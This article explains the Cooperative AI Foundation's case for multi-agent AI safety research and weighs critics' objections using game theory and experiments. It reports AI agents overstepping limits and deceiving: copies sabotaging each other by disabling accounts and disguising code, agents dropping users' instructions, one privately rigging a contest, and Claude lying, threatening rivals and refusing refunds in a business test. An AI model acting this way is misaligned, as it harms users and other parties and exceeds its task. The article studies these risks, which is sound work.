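# The Cooperative AI Foundation's theory of change for AI safety and its critics

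## What the foundation is and what it argues

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) is a UK charity that funds research on how AI systems cooperate with each other and with people. It is mainly concerned with AI agents, systems that pursue goals with some independence from the people who deploy them. CAIF argues that a world with many such agents can go badly even if each agent is safe on its own, and that research begun now can help prevent this. This argument is the core of its theory of change, its account of how its activities lead to the outcome it wants.

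### Founding, funding and activities

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) became public on 4 May 2021 through a commentary in *Nature*, in which the political scientist Allan Dafoe and several co-authors argued that machines must learn to find common ground. On its first web page, the foundation announced a $15 million commitment from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit concerned with the quality of life of future generations. The funder is now called Macroscopic Ventures. According to its entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, it works on existential risks from conflict, catastrophic misuse of AI and the welfare of AI systems, and it invested in two early funding rounds of the AI company Anthropic.

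The foundation has had close ties to AI companies from the start. Its prospective trustees in 2021 included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Of the five current trustees, Dafoe and Thore Graepel work at Google DeepMind, and Jesse Clifton works for Macroscopic Ventures. The other two are Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador.

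CAIF's stated mission is to support research that improves the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI "for the benefit of all". Cooperative intelligence is, roughly, skill at promoting cooperation. CAIF uses "advanced AI" to mean today's best systems and those of the next 10 to 20 years, together with the networks of people and organisations around them.

Most of the Cooperative AI Foundation's (CAIF's) work is grantmaking. By early 2025 its grants ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median near £150,000. The first award on its list is $500,000 for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University that works on the decision theory and game theory of cooperating machines. CAIF also pays for PhD fellowships and runs summer schools, workshops and competitions. Tilli (2025), in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, gives figures for 2024: £657,000 in new grants, 16 PhD fellows out of 150 applicants,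 and a contest at a large machine learning conference that drew 878 submissions from 197 participants. In the consultation on the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, CAIF pressed for attention to multi-agent risks. Its largest public initiative so far is a fund of up to $10 million, which it opened in June 2026 with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, with support from Google.org.

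### The basic concepts

Much of the foundation's vocabulary comes from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which two of its present trustees, Dafoe and Graepel, co-wrote before the foundation existed. *Open Problems* defines a cooperation problem as a situation in which agents have opportunities to improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. An agent here may be a person, a machine or an organisation.

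In a mixed-motive setting, agents' goals partly overlap and partly clash. Such settings cover every case between pure common interest, where whatever is better for one agent is better for all, and pure conflict, where one side's gain is always the other's loss and cooperation is impossible.

Dafoe and colleagues argue that pure conflict is rare, even among the simplest games, in which two players each choose between two actions. Each player ranks the four possible outcomes from best to worst, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of rankings. Removing duplicates that differ only in how the actions are labelled leaves 144 distinct games, and in only six of them is one player's ranking the exact reverse of the other's. This count does not establish how often each kind of game occurs in real life, but they believe pure conflict is relatively rare there too. They also found that machine learning research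 focused more on conflict than economics did. In machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, around 10–15% of citations to multi-agent work went to studies of conflicting interests such as chess and poker, compared with 2% in economics.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "principal" for the individual, group or other entity on whose behalf an AI agent acts. Alignment means that the agent acts according to its principal's values and preferences. Dafoe and colleagues describe alignment as a "vertical" problem, between one agent and its principal, and cooperative AI as mainly about "horizontal" problems, among several principals whose preferences all count. Cooperative AI mostly leaves alignment to other researchers. It takes the principals' preferences as given and studies how they can do better together.

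CAIF exists to improve what it calls cooperative intelligence, the skills needed to promote cooperation between people, machines and organisations. But it says that defining these skills fully will take further research. Dafoe and colleagues had warned that without a precise scope the field might acquire "an amorphous cloud of meaning".

They do break the idea into four capabilities, and use self-driving cars to illustrate them:

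- Understanding is the ability to model what others believe, want and can do. A car needs to work out whether the pedestrian staring at a phone has noticed it.
- Communication includes building a shared language and overcoming mistrust. A car should recognise a police officer's wave, and be able to warn the cars behind it of debris on the road.
- Commitment is the ability to make a promise that others can rely on when breaking it would pay. One driver may let another into the lane only on the assurance that the other will keep moving across and not stay there.
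- Institutions are the rules and structures that make cooperation easier for a whole population, from informal norms to legal systems. Congestion pricing is the example on the roads.

Unlike the others, institutions belong to a group rather than to any one agent, so a researcher can work on cooperation without building a more cooperative agent.

The challenges also depend on who is cooperating. Dafoe and colleagues expect AI systems that cooperate with each other to communicate faster than human groups, follow rational strategy more closely, and sometimes use their own languages that people find hard to interpret. One CAIF grant supports a University of Washington project on whether self-interested AI agents develop norms for sharing a common resource. Cooperation between AI systems and people raises other difficulties. For example, self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles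 have struggled with human drivers who assert themselves by inching forward at a junction. Another grant funds researchers in Washington and Berkeley to test how language models negotiate with and deceive people in conversation. AI can also help people cooperate with each other, for example through translation or tools for reaching collective decisions. These categories overlap once each person has an AI assistant, because a negotiation between two people may then become largely one between their assistants.

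### The argument in five premises

CAIF has made its case piecemeal in research papers, strategy notes and calls for proposals. When it advertised for a chief executive in 2026, it listed "articulating a compelling theory of change" among the duties. The five premises below are a reconstruction from those documents, and the numbering is not CAIF's.

1. Many AI agents serving different principals will interact where the stakes are high.
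2. Their interaction can cause serious harm even if each agent is aligned with its principal.
3. Neither general progress in AI nor the market will fix this in time.
4. Research begun now can find remedies that developers and governments will adopt.
5. That research will help cooperation more than it helps coercion or collusion.

The fullest statement of premise 1 is in Hammond and colleagues' report, CAIF's first technical report. It has 44 authors and a disclaimer that their views are not necessarily the foundation's, though CAIF has since used it as a basis for funding decisions. Hammond and colleagues expect technical progress and publicity to keep driving adoption, including in financial trading and military strategy. They expect agents that act and adapt without waiting for a human to have an edge over systems that wait, and agents to meet more often as their numbers grow. This is still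 partly a forecast. In *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the CAIF call for proposals that opened the joint fund of June 2026, the funders acknowledged that most present-day cases involve teams of agents under a single principal, and that ecosystems of agents from different principals were only beginning to emerge.

The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) stated premise 2 in its strategy for that year: AI systems that are "perfectly safe on their own" can still do harm when they interact. Hammond and colleagues give one reason that follows almost from the definition of alignment. Aligning agents with two principals whose interests diverge does not prevent conflict, because each agent faithfully pursues its own principal's interests. Their other reasons apply even without conflicting interests. Errors that are tolerable in one system can compound across a network, and a group of agents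 may have dangerous capabilities that no member has alone.

Premise 3 combines two claims. The one about general progress is less obvious, because more capable systems should be better at talking to and predicting each other. Hammond and colleagues do expect miscoordination, the failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal, to become less of a problem as general capabilities improve. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion. They use "conflict" broadly, for cases where agents with different goals end up with an outcome that could be improved for some without making any worse off. Collusion is when agents cooperate although they are meant to compete or act independently. Both problems stem from what the agents are pursuing, and greater skill in pursuing it may make the result worse.

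Hammond and colleagues note that many multi-agent risks are collective action problems, in which everyone would benefit from a remedy but no single company gains enough to pay for it. They still expect companies to do some of the work. Developers will probably build protocols that let agents communicate, because these make agents more useful and earn money, whereas tools for reporting incidents and monitoring agents are likely to be undersupplied. The funders of the June 2026 call also expected market forces to solve some of the problems and others to "fall through the gaps". Google DeepMind is one of these funders, which suggests that at least one large developer sees reason to pay for some of the missing work, though it does not refute the premise that the market will leave gaps.

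The words "in time" matter more now. In the job advertisement already mentioned, *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), the Cooperative AI Foundation wrote that advanced agents were entering society on "much shorter timelines" than it had previously expected. This strengthens the case for urgency, but it also leaves less time for research to pay off, which makes premise 4 harder to satisfy.

Premise 4 has an early source in Dafoe and colleagues, who wrote that "all else equal, earlier is better in cooperation research". They reasoned that cooperation depends on inherited vocabularies, norms, protocols and institutions, and that a society that deploys AI widely before working these out may get stuck with poor ones. Hammond and colleagues list directions researchers can pursue now, including secure protocols for interactions between agents and methods for agents to learn to reward each other for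 cooperating. These documents give less attention to adoption. The 2024 strategy mentions overcoming the limited attention that cooperative AI receives from academia, AI companies and governments, and CAIF has since added to its policy work with a memo on principles for governing multi-agent AI, announced in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026). But getting a government's attention is far from enough to get it to adopt a remedy, and Tilli concedes that it is still too early to judge the long-term impact of many grants.

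Premise 5 addresses CAIF's own worry that some cooperative capabilities are dual-use, meaning they can also serve harmful ends. Understanding other agents also helps with deceiving them, and an agent that can commit to a promise can also commit to a threat. The foundation says it wants "differential progress", meaning faster progress on capabilities that raise social welfare across many environments than on dual-use ones. CAIF states this only as an aim, but its theory of change also requires that funders can distinguish the two kinds of capability well enough to act on the difference.

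The five premises cover the part of CAIF's case that concerns risk. The foundation also thinks AI could help people with cooperation problems they have never managed to solve, such as climate change and international conflict. That could be true even if premise 2 were false, and it would then be a reason other than safety to fund some of the same research.

### How CAIF chooses what to fund

CAIF judges possible work by importance, neglectedness and tractability, as a growing number of philanthropic organisations do. Tractability means roughly what it does for any funder, which is whether a research area lends itself to progress. The other two criteria differ from those academics usually apply. A researcher may call a result important because it settles a central question in the field, but CAIF also requires that it be likely to help build more cooperative AI systems. Work is neglected if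 it would not happen otherwise. In academia, several groups racing to solve one problem is often a sign that the problem is worth solving, but CAIF treats it as a reason to spend its money elsewhere, because somebody will probably solve the problem anyway.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for proposals, *Research Grants 2025* (2025), shows how the tests work in practice. CAIF said it was unlikely to fund research aimed at commercially valuable results or patents, since such work can usually attract other money. It would generally not consider work on aligning one AI agent with one human principal. It rated work on agents with the same objectives much lower for impact because it believed the most important failures occur between agents with different objectives. It listed coordination between autonomous vehicles, the leading illustration in 2020, as an application too narrow to excite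 the foundation. The joint call of June 2026 made the neglectedness test more demanding. Under the heading "philanthropic fit", the test is whether a clear market, coordination or incentive failure makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem.

The question of philanthropic fit in effect applies premise 3 to a single project. None of the three tests applies premise 5. A project could be important, neglected and tractable and still make agents better at making threats, so CAIF has to weigh differential progress separately.

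## Whether aligning each AI separately is enough

Suppose two companies draw water from the same reservoir, and each lets an AI agent decide how much to take. An agent cooperates if it holds back and defects if it takes all it can. The table lists company A's payoff first, then company B's. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

| | B's agent cooperates | B's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
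| A's agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A's agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both agents are perfectly aligned, so each does whatever is best for its own company. If B's agent cooperates, A's agent gets its company 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B's agent defects, A's agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so A's agent defects. B's agent is in the same position, so it defects too. Each company ends up with 1, when each could have had 3 if both agents had cooperated, even though neither agent made a mistake or disobeyed.

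The example establishes premise 2 in principle, but it doesn't show how often real interactions look like this. The companies in it have no contract, no regulator and no second round in which to retaliate. People often face such dilemmas and have found ways around many of them, so most of the disagreement is about whether AI agents will find ways around them too, and whether anyone needs to fund research to help.

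### Miscoordination

Hammond and colleagues count a failure as miscoordination only if the agents have identical preferences over outcomes, as teammates who win or lose together do. Two agents that both want a prize only one can have do not meet this condition, because each prefers the outcome in which it gets the prize.

Mutual defection at the reservoir counts as conflict because both companies would prefer 3 to 1. The 5–0 outcome may be unfair to the company that gets nothing, but it doesn't count as conflict, because any improvement for that company would leave the other worse off. Hammond and colleagues also name seven risk factors that can lead to these failures or to collusion: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or capabilities that only the group has), and weaknesses in multi-agent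 security.

Their own experiment on miscoordination is now mainly of historical interest. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on an Indian rule to pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The result is close to what anyone would predict for two drivers taught opposite rules, and it shows only that agents can be competent separately but incompatible with each other.

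Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink mainly because agents will communicate better. If agents share a goal and can talk, one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, since none has a reason to lie. The researchers expect miscoordination to persist mainly where decisions must be made in a split second or communicating takes a lot of resources.

Experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) mostly bear this out. Anthropic gave swarms of up to 80 agents twelve hours to build an online fantasy game together. Agents running on two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code in the largest swarms, but most of the changes clashed or went nowhere. Newer models got most of their changes accepted, though Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely by keeping each agent to its own files. Only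 Sonnet 5 managed to share files and still get its changes through. (All the games were bad.)

In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents, each holding a different part of the evidence, had to choose between two options. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on other models only 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so even the best model did worse as a group than alone.

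### Whether better reasoners cooperate less

Experiments with reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, gave early support to the worry that conflict may grow with capability. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) ran 100 trials of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated in 95 trials and its reasoning model o1 in 16. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 and its reasoning version in 3. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped only from 100 to 96 with reasoning switched on, and DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in just 3 even without explicit reasoning.

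Li and Shirado then had groups of four play ten rounds of a public goods game, in which players can contribute points to a common pot that is doubled and split equally among them. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions. A user choosing between the two models would therefore have a reason to pick o1, even though groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

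Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used a longer version with seven agents, 15 rounds and the option of paying to punish or reward others. Each agent received 20 tokens a round, and the pot grew by a factor of 1.6 before its members split it equally. With all seven agents in one pot, each contributed token returned only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to its contributor. The four conventional models never free-rode, defined as contributing 5 tokens or fewer, while the reasoning model o1-mini free-rode 69% of the time. Its successor, o3-mini, free-rode 7%, 0% and 30% of the time at its low, medium and high reasoning settings.

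Larger comparisons have since made reasoning look less important. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the reservoir example. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer explained more of the variation than its reasoning ability, size or generation did. Across generations, cooperation fell in OpenAI's small models and rose in Google's. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), most of the models cooperated more than people did. When partners changed between rounds, people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while Gemma and Falcon cooperated more than 87% of the time.

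These high rates do not show that alignment prevents conflict. An agent that cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma gives up some of its principal's payoff. If the principal cares only about that payoff, the agent is cooperating because of a disposition its developer trained into it, and Affonso found that such dispositions can change sharply from one version to the next. Principals can also tell their agents to put the principal's interests first.

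### What gets selfish agents to cooperate

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) began *CoopEval*, a study that CAIF partly funded, by telling six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, games in which individual and collective interests clash. The recent models defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

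Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in ways that can make cooperation the better choice. One such change is a contract. Suppose the agents in the reservoir example agree that whoever defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 3 points. Defecting against a cooperator now brings 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector brings 0 + 3 = 3, more than the 1 from defecting as well. Cooperation is now better whatever the other agent does, even though both agents are as selfish as before.

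Repeating the game can also sustain cooperation. Let δ be the chance of another round after each one, and suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. Cooperating throughout yields an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). Defecting at once yields 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ is one half or more. *CoopEval* used δ = 0.8 and slightly different payoffs that give the same threshold.

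The table shows how much of the possible gain the models achieved, where 0% is what they would earn if everyone defected and 100% is what they would earn if everyone cooperated.

| What Tewolde and colleagues added | Share of the gain achieved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| New partners each round, with records that include partners' earlier partners | 23% |
| New partners each round, with records of the partner's own play | 32% |
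| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that agents can let decide for them | 70% |
| Contracts for payments between agents | 80% |

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users gradually switching to whichever models scored best. The gain fell from 7% to 2% with no mechanism, but rose to 99% or more with repetition, mediation or contracts. The models' stated reasons for cooperating were mostly self-interested, so capable agents do seem able to work out for themselves how to cooperate once the rules reward it.

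But someone has to supply those rules. Contracts need enforcement and mediators need to be trustworthy, and *CoopEval* assumed both. Reputation did worst, and it is the mechanism closest to an open market where agents keep meeting strangers. The games were also tiny, and every player knew the payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be stable under their mechanisms, but everyone defecting remains stable too.

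### Few developers and similar models

A handful of companies make most of the leading models, so agents that meet may often be close copies of each other. Premise 1 can still hold, because it is about different principals. The two reservoir companies could use the same model and still want different things.

Similarity might also help. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument from decision theory that an agent facing a near copy should expect it to make the same choice. In the reservoir example, the only realistic outcomes would then be 3 each or 1 each, so both agents should cooperate. Hammond and colleagues present this as a research direction rather than a prediction.

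In Anthropic's shared-codebase experiment, such reasoning could have helped copies of the same model. Anthropic told three copies to each rewrite one piece of software in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. Each run lasted up to four hours, with 120 runs per model. Anthropic reports that, with every model it tested, the copies soon assumed the others were deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage one another. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and disguised their own code as another copy's.

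How the runs ended depended heavily on the model. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of them, sometimes after one copy had locked the others out and then undone the lockout. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest between the programming languages, and the losers dropped their users' instructions. Before one such contest, the agent working in Rust privately looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

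Anthropic concludes that coordination does not emerge naturally from greater intelligence or from aligning individual agents. The experiment supports only part of this conclusion. It shows that being copies of one another was not enough to keep the agents from fighting. But a newer model reached truces far more often, so something in its general development probably helped. The sabotage was also bad behaviour by individual agents, since few users would want an agent to plant malware to finish a routine job. Aligning each agent better might have prevented the worst of the sabotage, though the users would still have wanted incompatible things.

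Similarity between agents can also cause harm. Anthropic ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents could talk, and they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment. When agents had to share a computer system with limited bandwidth, they flooded it with requests, in one run submitting 2.4 million jobs, of which the system accepted 117.

However, having few developers may make a remedy easier to introduce. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Torges (2021) argued that aligning AI systems does not sufficiently address the risk of catastrophic bargaining failure between them, but that developers might be in a good position to prevent it. This would make premise 4 easier to satisfy if developers wanted to act.

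### Whether alignment should come first

The most direct challenge to CAIF's priorities predates the foundation and comes from Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. He was replying to *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, in which Critch (2020) claimed that alignment work was generally unhelpful for preventing extinction-scale risks from AI, and that the harder problems involved many people and many AI systems. Christiano replied that if developers solve alignment for one AI and one user, there are obvious ways to build on that. Firms and governments could use the same techniques to align AI with an organisation, and AI systems representing individuals could take part in markets and democracies. He agreed that many important problems would remain, but asked which of them needed new technical research. He thought improving institutions was among the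 most valuable things anyone could do, but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it.

Critch answered that giving everyone an aligned AI increases each person's agency without making society any healthier, and might even hasten a destructive outcome. On this view, an AI system also has to fit into society, which means others must be able to see what it is doing and that it is fair. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, took a position in between, arguing that the main problem is who controls the AI if one system dominates, but that if there are many powerful systems, they need to be good at coordinating. Kosoy thought that any sufficiently capable AI might coordinate well automatically, but that nobody could count on it.

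The later experiments fit parts of both positions. Contracts are an ordinary human institution, and the models in *CoopEval* used them well with no special training, much as Christiano would expect. But Anthropic points out that agents currently enter a market with no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to. Existing institutions will need adapting before agents can rely on them, and some of that work is technical, such as giving agents lasting identities so they can build reputations.

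These arguments don't settle which problem should get additional funding. Christiano's argument doesn't refute premise 2, and he said he was not proposing to put all hopes on alignment. But his argument weakens the case for CAIF if institutions can adapt without CAIF's kind of research. CAIF's best reply is that far more people already work on alignment, which makes premise 3 important.

### Company incentives and neglect

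Companies have good commercial reasons to fix miscoordination, because customers who pay for a team of agents want them to work together. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for CAIF in August 2026, Anderson notes that the only multi-agent training that companies have publicly described prepares agents to work as subordinates of another agent. The agents in such a team normally all serve one principal.

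Commercial incentives can encourage conflict between agents, since customers may prefer an agent that gets the better of other people's agents. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to run businesses and resist exploitation by other agents, Claude began to lie, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which models run competing businesses. The behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, after Anthropic dropped that training. Ordinary product development produced the problem, and the developer removed it once a test had exposed it. This is evidence against the most pessimistic version of premise 3, but it also suggests that correcting such problems depends heavily on having tests that reveal them.

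Until recently, there was little sign that leading AI companies were working on multi-agent safety. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They classed none as multi-agent safety and did not expect the companies to gain much more incentive to work on it. The count of zero somewhat overstates the neglect, because they put each paper only in its best-fitting category, could not count unpublished work, and left out more general papers on multi-agent interaction, which DeepMind in particular had published.

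In 2026 companies do some work on multi-agent safety, as Anthropic's experiments show, but routine testing remains limited. Anderson found only two examples in system cards, the documents in which companies report tests of a new model: Vending Bench Arena and a set of basic multi-agent capability tests for Anthropic's Opus 5. Tewolde and colleagues found only two benchmarks on multi-agent systems among the hundreds that popular leaderboards track. Multi-agent safety therefore still looks neglected, though a philanthropist can no longer assume that companies will do none of the work.

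### Whether early research finds usable remedies

Premise 4 holds only if early research suits the AI systems people eventually build. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, questioned whether it would in the Alignment Newsletter in 2021. He thought that achieving CAIF's aims would make the world better in expectation, and was most enthusiastic about AI that helps others cooperate. But he was unsure about multi-agent reinforcement learning, the method CAIF's founders had promoted, in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. He suggested that it might be better to train a large language model and then use human judgments to make it cooperative.

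Shah was right to question the method. Language models became the basis for most of the agents discussed here, and Hammond and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that techniques for teaching agents to reward each other's cooperation had not yet substantially transferred to language models. Shah's alternative has a weakness too. Tewolde and colleagues object that training models to be cooperative depends on developers and users choosing to do it, when competition may reward those who don't. The older ideas that have transferred best are contracts and mediators, which come from game theory. They do not depend on how an agent learned to make decisions, so *CoopEval* could test them on language models without retraining the models.

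Adoption is harder to find than research. *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026), a report by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, treats failures in the interaction between agents as a separate governance problem and discusses controls for them. At least one government has therefore taken up the subject, but getting developers to change how their agents deal with each other will take much more than a report.

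## Whether cooperative skill is also a dangerous capability

Coercion means getting something from another party by threats or force. To do it well, an agent needs to understand its target, send messages the target believes, and commit itself to following through. A good cooperator needs much the same abilities. This overlap is a reason to doubt premise 5, that CAIF's research will help cooperation more than it helps coercion or collusion.

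The field's own founders have described the problem in the most detail. Dafoe and colleagues discussed it at length in 2020. Published critics who name CAIF are hard to find. Rohin Shah, who named it in 2021, acknowledged some arguments against making AI more cooperative, but his own doubts were about method.

### Understanding and communication

An agent that knows what another agent wants can propose a deal that suits both. Max Kleiman-Weiner presented evidence for this in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates in Cooperative AI* seminar series. He modelled theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, and used the model to build an agent that cooperates with those it infers are like itself. In evolutionary simulations, this agent led to cooperation in a wider range of games and outcompeted simpler agents that lacked theory of mind.

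But the same knowledge also shows where the other agent is weak. In *opponent shaping*, an agent chooses its moves to influence what another agent, which is still learning, will learn to do later. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applied the technique to language models, and whether it hurt or helped the other player depended on the game. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in matching pennies (where one side's gain is the other's loss) and in chicken (where each side tries to make the other back down), the shapers steered their opponents toward whatever gave the shaper the highest payoff. In a stag hunt, where both players do best if they trust each other, and in a modified prisoner's dilemma, shaping led to outcomes that were good for both.

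Communication skills have the same problem. According to Dafoe and colleagues, an agent in a mixed-motive setting has to learn to send messages that others take as honest and to recognise deception in the messages it receives. Both abilities also help an agent that lies. Deception is a particular problem in these settings because no one has a reason to listen in pure conflict. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Blumenkamp and Prorok in which an agent with partly conflicting interests learned to use a shared communication channel to manipulate the others.

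Even knowledge of institutions is dual-use. Dafoe and colleagues note that someone who understands how to design institutions for cooperation may also know how to make people obedient or bend the rules to serve a few.

### Commitment and threats

In the reservoir example, a single commitment solves the dilemma. If A's agent commits to cooperate if and only if B's agent does, B's agent can get 3 by cooperating or 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. The commitment has to be conditional, as Dafoe and colleagues point out. If A's agent promised to cooperate no matter what, B's agent would do best by defecting.

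Conditional commitments also make threats work. Suppose agent A demands 4 units of value from agent B and threatens to destroy 6 units of B's value if B refuses. A would lose 1 unit by carrying out the threat.

| Who has committed | What happens | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | B refuses and A does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Only A, to carry out the threat | B pays | 4 | −4 |
| A to the threat, B to refusing | A carries out the threat | −1 | −6 |
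| B to refusing, and A finds out first | A makes no threat | 0 | 0 |

Without commitment, A's threat is not credible, because B knows that once it has refused, A would lose 1 by carrying out the threat and gain nothing. If only A has committed, B must choose between losing 4 and losing 6, so it gives in. If B has also committed to refusing, neither can back down and both lose.

B's commitment protects it only if A finds out in time. Suppose A can't tell whether B has committed, and puts the chance at *p*. A's expected gain from committing to the threat is then 4(1 − *p*) − *p* = 4 − 5*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 80%. A can therefore gain from threatening even if most of its targets would refuse. If A makes the threat unaware that B has committed, B loses 6 instead of 4. Each side has a reason to commit visibly before the other does, which can lead to what Hammond and colleagues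 call a commitment race.

Refusing can still be better for B if B expects more demands. It leaves B 2 worse off than giving in would this time, but B avoids losing 4 whenever the refusal deters a later demand. Hammond and colleagues make a similar point about states that refuse to negotiate with terrorists.

AI could strengthen both helpful and harmful commitments. An AI system could commit to erasing private information shared with it, which no person can reliably do. But Hammond and colleagues note that ransomware also works better if the hacker can credibly promise to restore the victim's data. They add that some threats may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to automate them. The Soviet Union did something like this with Perimeter, an automated system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated.

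Agents can also end up in damaging disputes by misreading each other's commitments. Shah summarised an example from Jesse Clifton, now a CAIF trustee, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the second player has always turned down anything under $4. It may be building a reputation, or it may have committed to always refusing unfair offers. Both explanations fit its record, however long that record is. In a one-off game, a proposer who assumes the second player was building a reputation will offer $1, expecting it to accept. If the second player is committed to refusing unfair offers, both get nothing.

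### Punishment and competition

The remedies that worked in the reservoir example also include threats, of a payment under the contract and of permanent defection in the repeated game. Dafoe and colleagues say that punishment is often critical for sustaining cooperation, and that legal contracts help people cooperate by letting each party agree in advance to be punished for breaking the deal. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) go further in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They want cooperating AI systems to rein in power-seeking ones, which would presumably take some force.

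An agent that can't punish anyone is therefore easy to exploit, but one that can punish credibly has most of what it needs for extortion. Threatening to defect permanently benefits both reservoir companies, raising their payoffs from 1 each to 3 each, whereas A's threat to destroy B's value only transfers 4 from B to A. An agent could be equally good at making both kinds of threat, so training it to punish well doesn't determine which kind it will make. Hammond and colleagues suggest that carefully calibrated punishments would support cooperation better than a general trait such as vengefulness.

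Competition causes a similar difficulty in training. Dafoe and colleagues call competition between groups one of the greatest drivers of cooperative competence, because groups whose members work together well tend to beat groups whose members don't. Such competition might therefore be a good way to teach AI agents to cooperate, but they would probably also learn to coerce and compete. Some evidence of this comes from language models. Hammond and colleagues cite 2023 work by Fu and colleagues, which found that repeated play and self-critique made models more aggressive bargainers. Claude also began to threaten rivals after Anthropic trained it to run businesses.

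### Whether broad cooperative skill does more good than harm

Dafoe and colleagues' defence was the Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial, which holds that large increases in cooperative competence tend to improve welfare overall if many parties share in them. They gave three arguments for it and were fairly open about the weaknesses of each.

One argument for improving cooperative skill is that cooperation, by definition, directly benefits the cooperators, while any harm to outsiders is a side effect. If nearly everyone becomes a better cooperator, it seems plausible that the direct gains will usually outweigh the side effects. But the harm can still exceed the gain in a given case, and Dafoe and colleagues agree that the balance depends on the social context. The argument also depends on the skills spreading widely. When only A can commit, B loses 4, and the best AI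 agents may well reach some people and companies long before others.

Another argument is that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out. If two chess players both train hard, the balance between them may hardly change. Gains in cooperative skill add up instead, and people have good reason to help others cooperate better, whereas few would teach a rival to extort them. Dafoe and colleagues say the cancelling works best when coercion only transfers wealth, but they think destructive abilities often cancel too, through deterrence. They point out that nuclear weapons have not led to more destruction, because leaders who have them have been much more careful with each other.

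The threat example shows when this fails. If B commits first and A knows it, the two abilities cancel and the result is 0, 0. If both commit without knowing what the other has done, the result is −1, −6, so giving both agents the ability leaves them jointly 7 worse off than if neither had it. Deterrence depends on each side knowing what the other will do and having time to act on it, and AI agents that act very fast or hide their commitments could undermine both conditions. The nuclear record is also weak evidence that deterrence is safe, since a single failure could outweigh decades of restraint.

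The historical argument is that larger cooperative structures have tended to do better than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones. Single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms, and tribes to cities and then states. Dafoe and colleagues infer that better cooperation will plausibly favour larger, more inclusive arrangements. But they also write that competition between groups plausibly drove all of these transitions. A state that absorbed its neighbours by force counts as a success for large-scale cooperation even if its neighbours were worse off. The history is decent evidence that cooperation helps groups win, but much weaker evidence that it makes most people better off along the way.

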